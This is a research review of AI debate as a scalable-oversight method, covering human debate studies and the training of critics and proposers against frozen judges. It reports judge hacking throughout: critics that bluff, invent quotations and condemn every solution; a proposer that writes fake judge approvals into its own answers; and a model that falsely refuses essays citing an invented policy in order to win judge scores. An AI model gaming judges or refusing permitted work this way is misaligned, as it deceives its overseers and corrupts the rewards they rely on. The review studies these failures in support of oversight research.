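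Carro and colleagues' judges began with beliefs about the subject, while Recchia and colleagues' participants mainly had a belief about the model's reliability. Carro and colleagues' debaters also presented the opposing case directly, so judges didn't have to find it. Either difference might explain why the judges improved. They still chose the wrong claim in 42% of debates, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues say the benefit extended to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

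### Earlier debates between people

In the first experiments on debates about long texts, in 2022 and 2023, people wrote the arguments. All of these experiments used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Guan and Hou later used for training.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 words. They did better when they also saw short excerpts that the writers had selected. Adding a written argument for each answer gave no clear further benefit. The researchers thought this might be because the arguments didn't respond to each other.

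*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether counterarguments help judges. Professional writers produced a counterargument to each argument, and judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counterarguments and 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counterarguments, they gave higher scores to those for the correct answer, but this better material didn't make the judges more accurate.

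Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a different design. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges couldn't read the story and saw only passages the debaters quoted, but they could question both debaters and decide when to stop. They were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancy sessions, in which one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

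Michael and colleagues offer several explanations for the contrast. Their debaters had to anticipate another round of criticism, which discouraged lying. Judges could ask about anything they didn't understand. They also had to rely on the debaters, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim the story and ignore the arguments.

The two groups also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments helped people who could already consult the text, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing advocates were better than one unreliable advocate. Two advocates could be better than one without helping people who can consult the text, so the results don't contradict each other.

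### Clear arguments that judges missed

Michael and colleagues also examined why judges had chosen the wrong answer. Their published percentages correspond to about 24 such debates, and a debate could have more than one cause of error. In 38% of these debates, or about nine, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. That is roughly 6% of all the human debates, and it is the closest these experiments come to a direct count of verdicts the honest side lost because the judge overlooked a sound argument.

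Judges also sometimes gave the honest debater too little chance to respond. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a mistaken intuition of the judge's. Most often, in 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which better debaters could fix without any change in the judge.

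The count of nine is only a rough guide. The researchers knew the right answers when they labeled the errors, which may have made overlooked arguments seem clearer than they did during the debate. They also labeled only the debates that judges got wrong, so the count leaves out arguments that judges missed while still choosing the right answer.

Irving and colleagues proposed that judges treat one exposed lie as decisive. Michael and colleagues did not give their judges this rule, but the judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, because the honest debater had misread the story or the dishonest debater had convinced the judge that the honest one was lying. A rule that increases the reward for valid refutations can also lead judges to reward debaters for false accusations.

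The 84% accuracy may not hold for judges with strong opinions or for debaters trained to beat them. In 91% of the debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they had little prior belief to overcome. The researchers also acknowledged that dishonest debaters might have better strategies that their participants hadn't found. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, but GPT-4 was a weak persuader that often repeated quotations and argued poorly for wrong answers.

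AI systems have since become much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed people's political opinions more than elite competitive debaters did, and that the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. But each conversation had only one persuader, so no opponent challenged the claims. In a debate between two equally skilled models, both the false claims and the refutations would become more persuasive, and the experiment can't show which would gain more.

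## What critics learn when trained against a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues ran the closest existing test of whether a critic can learn to win by telling the truth. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write solutions to mathematics problems and trained only the critic, using ground-truth answers to set its reward. In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly saying whether each solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems it hadn't trained on. In the other version, it earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading the critic's comments, and it improved only slowly.

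The model could evidently learn to recognize wrong solutions, but it had trouble getting the judge to agree. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too noisy to give a clear training signal or that it too rarely changed its initial verdict. They did not establish the cause, and a slow rise in reward fits both explanations, because random errors shrink the differences between credit rates and so does a judge that ignores the critic in most debates. Having the judge vote repeatedly on the same critique could show which explanation is right. A noisy judge would split its votes, whereas an unresponsive one would keep voting as it does when there is no critique.

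The judge may not be at fault. A critic can classify a solution by solving the problem independently and comparing the answers, without finding the mistake, but it needs an argument the judge can follow to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues did not examine these critiques in detail, so it is not known whether the critic offered valid refutations that the judge rejected.

The persuading critic also had to support correct solutions, which a critic in an ordinary debate has no reason to do. This makes its reward harder to interpret, because the average could rise slowly even while the critic got much better at refutation. Suppose that 75% of the solutions are correct and the judge already accepts nearly all of them. If the judge went from crediting 30% of the critic's refutations to crediting 60%, the critic's average reward would rise by only 7.5 percentage points.

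### Training with and without a critic

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer and critic together on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students. The debating model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

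For comparison, the researchers also trained proposers with the same judge but no critic, and one with ground-truth answers in place of the judge. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with ground-truth rewards, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on ground truth. The two-point gain is probably real. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools four debate runs with different critic settings and three runs without a critic, and there was only one run with ground-truth rewards.

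Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising, but in debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This difference matters more than the one at the peak, because a developer who has no ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

The judge's verdicts followed the same pattern. The researchers scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The score declined steadily without a critic but held up for much longer in debate.

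Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished by lunch. The question is how many orders are possible for the remaining typing. The proposer answered 128 and added remarks in which "Bob" could find no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge accepted the answer.

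The proposer had assumed that letter 9 always arrives before the secretary types any of the letters that remain. But the secretary may already have typed it before lunch, or may type some of the other letters before it arrives. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, this gives $k+2$ possibilities, and the correct answer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

A critic could have made this objection in one sentence, and the judge could easily have checked it.

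To see how long each role kept improving, the researchers matched each version of the critic against slightly earlier and later versions of the proposer. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%.

### What the trained critics argued

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. This happened whether it was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against every solution, because the critic always got a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer.

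By late training the critic mainly used two kinds of argument. It pointed out skipped steps or unjustified claims in the proposer's argument, and the judge found these objections convincing. It also quibbled over ambiguous wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles won some votes but rarely a majority. Training still favors them over concessions, because a quibble that wins one of the judge's eight votes earns the critic 0.125, while a concession that the judge accepts earns nothing.

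Pointing out a skipped step does not always refute a solution here, because the judge was supposed to rule only on the final answer. The judge can't have been rejecting every solution with a skipped step, since its verdicts stayed about as accurate as before. But Kenton and colleagues don't report how often objections to skipped steps exposed a real error.

In one published debate, from 65% of the way through a training run with a 100-word limit, a trained critic won with a valid refutation. The problem was equivalent to finding the smallest possible value of $EF$ when $E+F=8$, where $E$ is the sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1 and $F$ is the sum of their reciprocals. The proposer showed that $E$ must be at least about 3.62 and assumed that it could equal this bound. The critic replied that the three numbers would then be the roots of a cubic equation with only one real root,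 so $E$ could not equal the bound.

The judge tried for a long time to solve the problem and failed, but it could still test the critic's claim. At the bound, the equation could have three real roots only if all three were equal, and that would require $E=3$. The judge therefore ruled against the proposer, whose answer was about 15.86. The true minimum is $22\sqrt{11}-57$, or about 15.97. Training had not removed this refutation, which gave the judge one specific claim to check. Kenton and colleagues chose the debate as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such refutations were.

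In another debate from about the same stage, the critic attacked a correct solution, accusing the proposer of using a condition for geometric sequences inconsistently. The judge worked through the algebra, found the objection mistaken and approved the solution.

Even the useful critiques contained a lot of bluster. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that the judge must rule against a catastrophic flaw. They had hoped for a critic more like a highly motivated defense attorney, and they regard these tactics as judge hacking. But they say they mostly don't care what the critic argues, because at deployment they would keep only the proposer's first answer.

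That attitude is reasonable as long as wrong answers still lose more often than right ones. This may stop being true for some errors if the critic stops making the refutations that expose them.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The critic's tactics got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could seldom solve a problem on its own. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem.

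The critic's valid objections were now almost all about places where the proposer had miscopied part of the problem or its own work. A judge can confirm a copying mistake by comparing two lines of text. With the stronger judge, the critic often argued that a step didn't follow, which a judge can confirm only by reasoning. This contrast is the best available sign that a judge's abilities affect which valid objections a critic makes, but the evidence comes from reading transcripts, and there are no published counts. It's also unclear whether the critic tried other valid refutations early in training and gave them up, or never tried them.

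Letting the proposer rebut the critique helped the weakened judge. Its verdicts held up best and were most accurate with a rebuttal, less so with a critique alone, and least with no critic. With a rebuttal, its accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the stronger judge. Rebuttals didn't help the stronger judge in preliminary tests, probably because its verdicts were already holding up.

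In one of the debates with a rebuttal, the proposer's answer was right, and the critic only asked the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. Kenton and colleagues call the critic's move a vague bluff. The critic may have been following instructions, since one of their two prompts told it to do this when it could find no error.

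The debates did not become more honest: the critic continued to bluff, and the proposer responded with capital letters, bold type and accusations. A rebuttal can make a bluff less likely to win, for example by showing that the critic invented a quotation. But a proposer that is good at rebuttals may also persuade the judge to reject a valid refutation. The experiment measured only the combined effect of the two, which was favorable.

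Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. Training overrode this instruction for the proposer, which returned to solving problems correctly because that was the easier way to win. The critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and it could keep winning this way because the judge still accepted the claims.

### Word limits

The critic did much more damage when it could write as much as it liked. In preliminary experiments, its critiques grew far longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor long critiques. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues got their results only after limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess. They applied the limit to what the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. They believe that judge hacking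 is the default result of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the players.

The limit can also penalize a valid refutation. Suppose a critic needs 300 words to explain a subtle error. If it uses them, it incurs the penalty even when it wins. If it shortens the explanation, it may leave out the step that would have convinced the judge. Either outcome lowers its reward, just as if the judge failed to recognize refutations that need a long explanation. Kenton and colleagues worry that the limit could cause the judge to miss subtle flaws.

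In their own runs, training went similarly whether critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and peak accuracy was about the same. If the limits had blocked many refutations that the judge would otherwise have credited, the critic with 150 words would probably have done better than the one with 50. The limits therefore seem to have done little harm on these problems. But errors in contest solutions can usually be stated briefly, which may not be true of errors in a long program or a scientific argument.

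### Critics that attack every answer

In another training experiment in 2026, critics exploited the judge much more successfully. The debating model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions were the harder ones from MATH, a standard set of contest problems. In a short format, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In a longer one, the proposer could then write a rebuttal, and the critic replied last.

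In the longer format, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often for not being a complete proof. It had also learned to say in its first turn that the solution looked correct and then attack it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same problem appeared when Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, but more slowly and less severely.

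The experimenters blame the rules more than the particular models. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, had no separate incentive to be honest, and spoke last. The experimenters did not count valid refutations, so the rise in rejected correct solutions shows only that spurious critiques became more successful. The critic may still have been pointing out real errors in the wrong solutions, or it may have stopped looking for them because the same attack worked on every solution.

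The proposer's accuracy on new problems kept rising even as the verdicts got worse. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy was between that of a proposer with no critic and that of one trained on the right answers. This was possible because the experimenters compared the proposer's reward for each attempt with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so a correct solution only had to win more often than a wrong one.

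In an invented example, four of eight answers are right. At first the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.55, and a right answer earns 0.25 more than that. Later the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The average is now 0.15, and a right answer earns 0.05 more. The incentive to be right remains, but it is a fifth as strong.

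Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had largely mastered this dataset before training began. They think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. A model can improve under such a limit simply by learning to finish its solutions within it. Accuracy did rise even without a critic.

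The main results come from a single random seed, although the experimenters say their other runs looked consistent. They also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. They offer the accuracy results as an illustration, not as a measurement of how much debate helps.

In both this experiment and the one by Kenton and colleagues, a critic with plenty of room to write learned to overwhelm the judge. Their results still seem to conflict on whether judges remain reliable under debate training. Tight word limits may explain much of the difference, since a 768-token turn can hold several times as many words as the strictest limits allowed. Kenton and colleagues also used harder problems and more capable models, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

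### Earlier training runs

Refutation could play little part in the first attempts to train debaters. For the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained models based on Claude 2 to argue about passages that the judge couldn't read. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. The debaters' skill was not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy.

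In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters that could respond to each other and kept the judge fixed. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with untrained ones, but refutation doesn't seem to explain the gain. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% of cases where it read two arguments written independently. It was also just as accurate in debates with no second round, and so no replies, as in those with one.

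The trained debaters learned to use evidence, quoting almost twice as many words from the passage as before. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutations had little effect on the verdicts. Either the debaters wrote poor refutations or the judge didn't benefit from good ones, and the data fit both explanations.

### How a blind spot spreads across questions

The same network writes every critique, so a tactic that wins on one question becomes more likely on others. Training therefore favors tactics that work on almost any question. A critic can complain that a solution isn't rigorous without understanding the problem, but the objection about the cubic equation is useful only for that solution. To produce similar refutations for other problems, the critic has to get better at finding errors in general.

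Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for this difference when they trained on only 20% of their problems. With ground-truth rewards, the model improved faster on the training problems but did worse on new ones. With the judge's rewards and no critic, the gap between training and new problems was much smaller. The researchers infer that learning to convince or hack a judge transfers more easily to new problems than learning to solve them correctly. A judge's exploitable errors may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that even a few problems on which hacking works could have an outsized effect on the rest.

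This evidence concerns proposers, so applying it to critics is an extrapolation. Memorization could also explain the pattern. A model trained with ground-truth rewards can do well on a small training set by memorizing answers, which would widen its gap without any hacking elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in their main experiment and say they don't understand it.

An invented example shows how a blind spot could spread this way. Suppose 60% of wrong answers contain an algebra error and 40% contain a counting error. The judge credits valid refutations of algebra errors 70% of the time, but it has a blind spot for counting errors and credits valid refutations of those only 10% of the time. It credits a complaint about rigor 50% of the time, whichever error the answer contains.

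A critic that learned a separate habit for each type of error would refute the algebra errors and use the complaint only on the counting errors. Now suppose that it can learn only one habit for both. Valid refutations win on average

$$0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.1=46\%$$

of the time, which is less than 50%. Training therefore favors the complaint everywhere, and the critic stops refuting algebra errors even though the judge would usually have credited those refutations.

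The same process can also keep the critic refuting counting errors, even though the judge seldom credits those refutations. If only 20% of the errors involved counting, valid refutations would win 58% of the time on average, and the critic would learn to refute errors in general, including counting errors. With these credit rates, the critic would learn to refute neither type if counting errors made up more than a third of the total.

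Real critics can presumably adapt to the question, but not perfectly. Finding a real error is also harder than making a generic complaint that fits any solution. A critic that finds only half of the algebra errors can refute only half of them, which gives the habit of making generic complaints a further advantage. A more flexible critic would refute the errors it found and make a generic complaint when it found none.

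### Where the remaining errors collect

When a critic stops making a certain kind of refutation, the proposer runs less risk in making the errors that refutation would expose. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that training AI systems that do safety research on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and further training could make them even harder to spot.

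Suppose a model makes two types of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of one type but only 10% of the other. They catch half of all errors at first. If those errors disappear, 90% of the remaining errors belong to the type reviewers usually miss. The model now makes half as many errors, but the same reviewers would catch only 18% of them, which could make its work look much safer than it is.

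Bowkis and colleagues present this as an argument, not as the result of an experiment. They accept that human researchers are also under pressure to produce work that reviewers will like, but expect training to apply this pressure more strongly to AI. In debate, a good critic should weaken the effect by pointing out errors the judge would have missed, but this doesn't work when the judge doesn't credit the refutation.

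### Nobody has tracked which refutations disappear

No published study appears to have sorted a critic's valid refutations by kind and tracked each kind through debate training. The experiments described here report accuracy, the quality of verdicts and general impressions of the critic's style. They show that critics stop conceding and adopt tactics that win. The idea that particular kinds of correct refutation also disappear is still only a prediction from theory.

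The closest measurement of how a critic changes during training comes from outside debate. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trained a critic alongside the AI agent it advised, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the critiques as coarse, medium or fine-grained. The critiques were mostly coarse at first, and precise comments about particular errors became much more common later. Training can therefore make critiques more specific, but the categories don't record whether a critique was correct, and this critic was giving advice rather than trying to win a verdict.

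In *CriPO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a different way training can discourage something good. They studied models that learn from a checklist, where a judge marks each item but the training method, GRPO, uses only the total score. In their example, four answers to one question score 6, 4, 4 and 3 points, and only the two 4-point answers satisfy a particular one-point item. Both are below the average of 4.25, so training makes these answers, and the good feature they share, less likely.

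Xia and colleagues call such an item a suppressed criterion. Throughout their training of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, more than 25% of samples contained at least one. The judge had recognized the good feature, but the credit for it was lost when the scores were added up. A critic could lose credit the same way if it made one valid objection among several bad ones and the judge rejected the whole critique. The 25% figure doesn't show that the model stopped producing these features, because training may have rewarded them on other questions.

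A direct test would start with a fixed set of wrong answers whose errors are known and sorted by kind. Researchers would have the critic respond to them at several stages of training, then count its valid refutations of each kind of error and how many of those the judge credited. The set has to stay fixed because the proposer is learning too. If the proposer stops making counting errors, the critic will have none to refute, whatever the judge rewards.

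Researchers would also have to determine whether the critic no longer finds a refutation or finds it but doesn't use it. They could ask the trained model, outside any debate, to locate the error in each answer. In both 2026 training experiments, the critic reasoned privately before writing its critique, so that reasoning might show cases where it noticed the real error but gave the judge a different objection.

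## Ways to make correct refutations pay

A critic will keep making a valid refutation only if no other response wins more often. A developer might achieve this by changing the judge, the judge's instructions or the critic's reward, but first needs to know which refutations the judge fails to credit.

### Planting errors to find blind spots

One way to test whether a judge rewards correct refutations, before any training, is to take correct solutions and plant one error in each that makes the final answer wrong. Someone then writes two critiques of each flawed solution, one that correctly explains the error and a spurious one of the same length and tone. The judge rules on the flawed solution once with each critique, and on the original solution with the spurious critique.

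This audit is a proposal, but similar audits have been published. Elasky and colleagues checked verdicts against ground truth but didn't sort the refutations by kind. Song planted errors but tested only whether models would find them.

The results in the table are invented, and each percentage is based on 100 rulings. The critic's gain from refuting is the first percentage minus the second. The proposer's gain from honesty is the higher of the first two percentages minus the third, as in the earlier model of what the proposer learns.

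| Planted error | Valid refutation wins | Spurious critique of flawed answer wins | Spurious critique of correct answer wins | Critic's gain from refuting (points) | Proposer's gain from honesty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopied number | 90% | 40% | 30% | +50 | +60 |
| Missed case | 35% | 50% | 30% | −15 | +20 |
| Intuitive but false step | 45% | 40% | 55% | +5 | −10 |

With these numbers, training would teach the critic to stop pointing out missed cases, because a spurious critique of the same answer wins more often. The proposer would still do better to get its cases right, since the judge rejects flawed answers more often than correct ones. When the error is an intuitive but false step, the critic has a slight incentive to keep refuting it, but the proposer wins more often with the false step than with the surprising truth. Averaged over the three kinds of error, valid refutations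 win 57% of the time and spurious critiques of flawed answers win 43%, so an audit that pooled the errors would find little wrong.

The judge should also rule on each flawed answer with no critique. If it rejects 30% of the answers with missed cases without a critique, refutations that win 35% of the time add only five points. Small gaps take many rulings to detect. With 100 independent rulings of each type, the 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 1.5 to 28.5 points, and detecting a five-point gap would take roughly 750 of each. Someone also has to confirm that the refutations are valid, and the grid-point debate showed that this is easy to get wrong.

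A bigger limitation is that the audit describes the judge before training, and training pushes models to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how large this effect can be by training two small models on grade-school math problems with a frozen judge. The strongest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 16% of one model's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training. For the other model, the rate rose from 22% to 54%. The errors were the models' own rather than planted, and there was no critic, so the judge had no refutations to credit. Still, the size of the increase suggests repeating any audit during training.

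### More capable judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that only experiments on people can resolve how human rationality, emotion and bias affect the alignment of AI. For debate, this raises the question of how able a judge must be for honest arguments to win reliably. In the simple model of training used earlier, a judge reaches that minimum when it credits valid refutations more often than spurious critiques. The invented audit suggests that each kind of error has its own minimum, since the same judge reaches it for miscopied numbers but not for missed cases.

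In Wang's experiments, training fooled every judge to some extent, but it fooled judges less if they had started out better at separating right answers from wrong ones (a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of model and judge). A judge's size did not reliably predict how easily it would be fooled. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the wrong answers from models that had started out identical. Even the strongest judge accepted an answer in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31, an error that a critic could have pointed out in one line.

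One might expect judges that reason before ruling to catch such things. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests such as essays, again without a critic. They trained judges of several sizes to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and later used that model to check the results. Some judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first.

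Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge learned to score well with that judge while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger non-reasoning judge only delayed this. Models trained with the main reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but the researchers read the answers and found that the scores were misleading. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, a trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest that its response was over, praised the refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. It did much the same in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected.

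The trick still fooled gpt-oss-120b after the judge's prompt was rewritten to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. In a creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses too.

Liu and colleagues, who ran the detective-story debates, report that others have proposed remedies such as checklists, explicit decision criteria and training in weighing evidence. Liu, Yu and colleagues, a different group, also tested written criteria in their experiment by giving a non-reasoning judge a rubric for each request. Before training, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 42 to 61 on a scale where 100 is perfect. After training, the judge with rubrics scored 89.7, slightly above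 the best reasoning judge at 89.3, yet models trained with it still learned to exploit it. A judge can therefore do well on a fixed set of examples and still be a poor source of rewards.

Training a judge on known answers has a similar weakness. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a judge trained this way with a fixed set of debaters, so it could learn only those debaters' tactics. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning, the judges still agreed well with it, but models learned to exploit them too.

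Debaters may also affect how carefully a judge reasons. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the frozen judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. In debate, the standard judge kept reasoning step by step through the solution and the critique.

Carro and colleagues propose using several judges, which few experiments have done. A majority vote won't reward a refutation that most judges miss. If three judges independently credit a refutation 30% of the time, the majority credits it only 22% of the time. A spurious critique that wins each judge's vote 60% of the time wins the majority 65% of the time. A panel is more useful when its members miss different refutations. If one judge credits a refutation 5% of the time and the other two credit it 90% of the time, the majority credits it 82% of the time.

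### Rules for refuted claims

The natural instruction to a judge is to rule for the side more likely to be right. According to one argument from an online discussion of debate, an honest judge who follows this instruction gives poor training feedback. Early in training, both debaters argue badly, so catching one in a lie is weak evidence of whose answer is right. Late in training, the proposer is nearly always right, and the judge comes to expect this.

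Suppose the proposer is right in 95% of debates, and a certain objection is three times as likely to come up when the answer is wrong as when it is right. An honest judge who hears it should raise the probability that the answer is wrong from 5% to about 14%, and still rule for the proposer, even if the objection is valid. If the judge could check the objection and found evidence 50 times as likely under a wrong answer as under a right one, the probability would rise to 72% and the critic would win. Honest judging therefore works worst for refutations that the judge can only partly confirm. One reply in the discussion suggested rewarding debaters according to the judge's stated probabilities, so the critic would get some credit for moving the judge from 5% to 14%.

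A stricter rule, familiar from school debating, treats a claim as refuted unless the refutation is refuted in turn. Like the one-flaw rule, it rewards the critic for exposing a flaw even if the proposer is probably right. Taken literally, it also means that whoever speaks last wins. If the debate ends after the critic's single reply, the critic wins even against a correct answer, because nobody can respond to the critique. If the proposer then gets a rebuttal, the proposer always wins instead.

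Under a milder version, a debater loses for saying something that the judge, with the opponent's help, recognizes as false. If neither debater does, the judge rules honestly. But this gives debaters no reason to support their claims. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list. An honest debater could give the sum of each half and invite a challenge, and the dispute would narrow until it reached two numbers. However, each extra sum gives the opponent another claim to attack. An opponent who states only a total makes no claim that the judge can recognize as false, and wins if the judge happens to trust that side more.

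The rules used in OpenAI's debate experiments at the end of 2019 dealt with part of this problem. When debaters disagreed about a subclaim, they began a new, shorter debate about it, and the judge decided the whole contest on that subclaim. A defender of this approach added that a debater who justified a claim should beat one who neither justified nor challenged anything. The judge would trust an unchallenged claim more if plenty of time remained to challenge it, though the defender acknowledged that how much more was an open research question. Another suggestion was to end debates at random so that no debater could count on the last word, although this would sometimes cut off a valid refutation.

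The 2026 training experiments didn't compare these rules, so nobody knows how they would change what critics learn.

### Changing what the critic is paid for

The experimenters whose critic learned to condemn every solution suggested two repairs that they had not yet tested. One is a large penalty when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. If a critique wins with probability $r$, the judge declares it spurious with probability $e$, and the penalty is $\lambda$, the critic earns on average

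$$r-\lambda e.$$

In the worked example, valid refutations win 30% of the time and spurious critiques 60%. Suppose the judge labels 10% of the valid refutations and 40% of the spurious critiques as spurious. With a penalty of 2 for each critique labeled spurious, a valid refutation scores 0.1 on average and a spurious critique −0.2. The critic then does best by refuting errors when it can and conceding otherwise, which is the behavior a developer would want.

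However, the same judge decides when the penalty applies, and a judge that misses a valid refutation may well call it spurious. If it did so 40% of the time, a valid refutation would earn −0.5 on average, and the penalty would discourage the refutations it was meant to protect. The proposer also needs a rebuttal turn to expose bad critiques. When Arcadia Alignment added one, selecting solutions by the judge's scores became more accurate on code and puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs.

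The other suggested fix is for both sides to submit their final statements at the same time, so that the critic no longer speaks last. But the critic could still save its main attack for that statement, and the proposer would have to guess what it would be.

Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws, which could spare the critic from having to attack a correct solution. In preliminary runs, this did no better than training without a critic. Replacing the trained critic with a frozen one was no better either.

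Another approach is to have the debaters cooperate. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters that don't know how the judge decides and must learn the right answers from its verdicts. They prove that in some cases opposed debaters can never learn the answers, while cooperating debaters make only a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperative version assumes that the critic raises counterarguments in good faith to lead the judge to the truth. Debate training exists because developers can't yet make that assumption.

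An external validator removes the need for good faith and persuasion. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, tested this idea. One model, the generator, writes a biography or a program. The critic names one probable fault, such as a wrong date or an input on which the program fails, and the validator checks only that. For biographies, the validator looks the fact up in Wikipedia. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

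The table shows what happened to eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic, reliable validator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic, reliable validator | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Random labels in place of the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

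The generator improved its score partly by stating fewer facts when the critic was frozen, but it stated more correct facts when the critic was trained. Training with random labels left the generator slightly worse than no training, so the benefit depended on a validator that was usually right.

Late in training, about 60% of the facts the trained critic flagged were correct. In a debate, some of those false accusations would probably have won. Here the critic lost its reward for each one, and the generator lost nothing.

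The evidence from programming is weaker. Over three rounds, a frozen critic's success rate at finding tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the rate for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. But the generator trained against that second critic solved only two more problems from a standard set of 164 than the generator trained against the frozen one (93.3% versus 92.1%).

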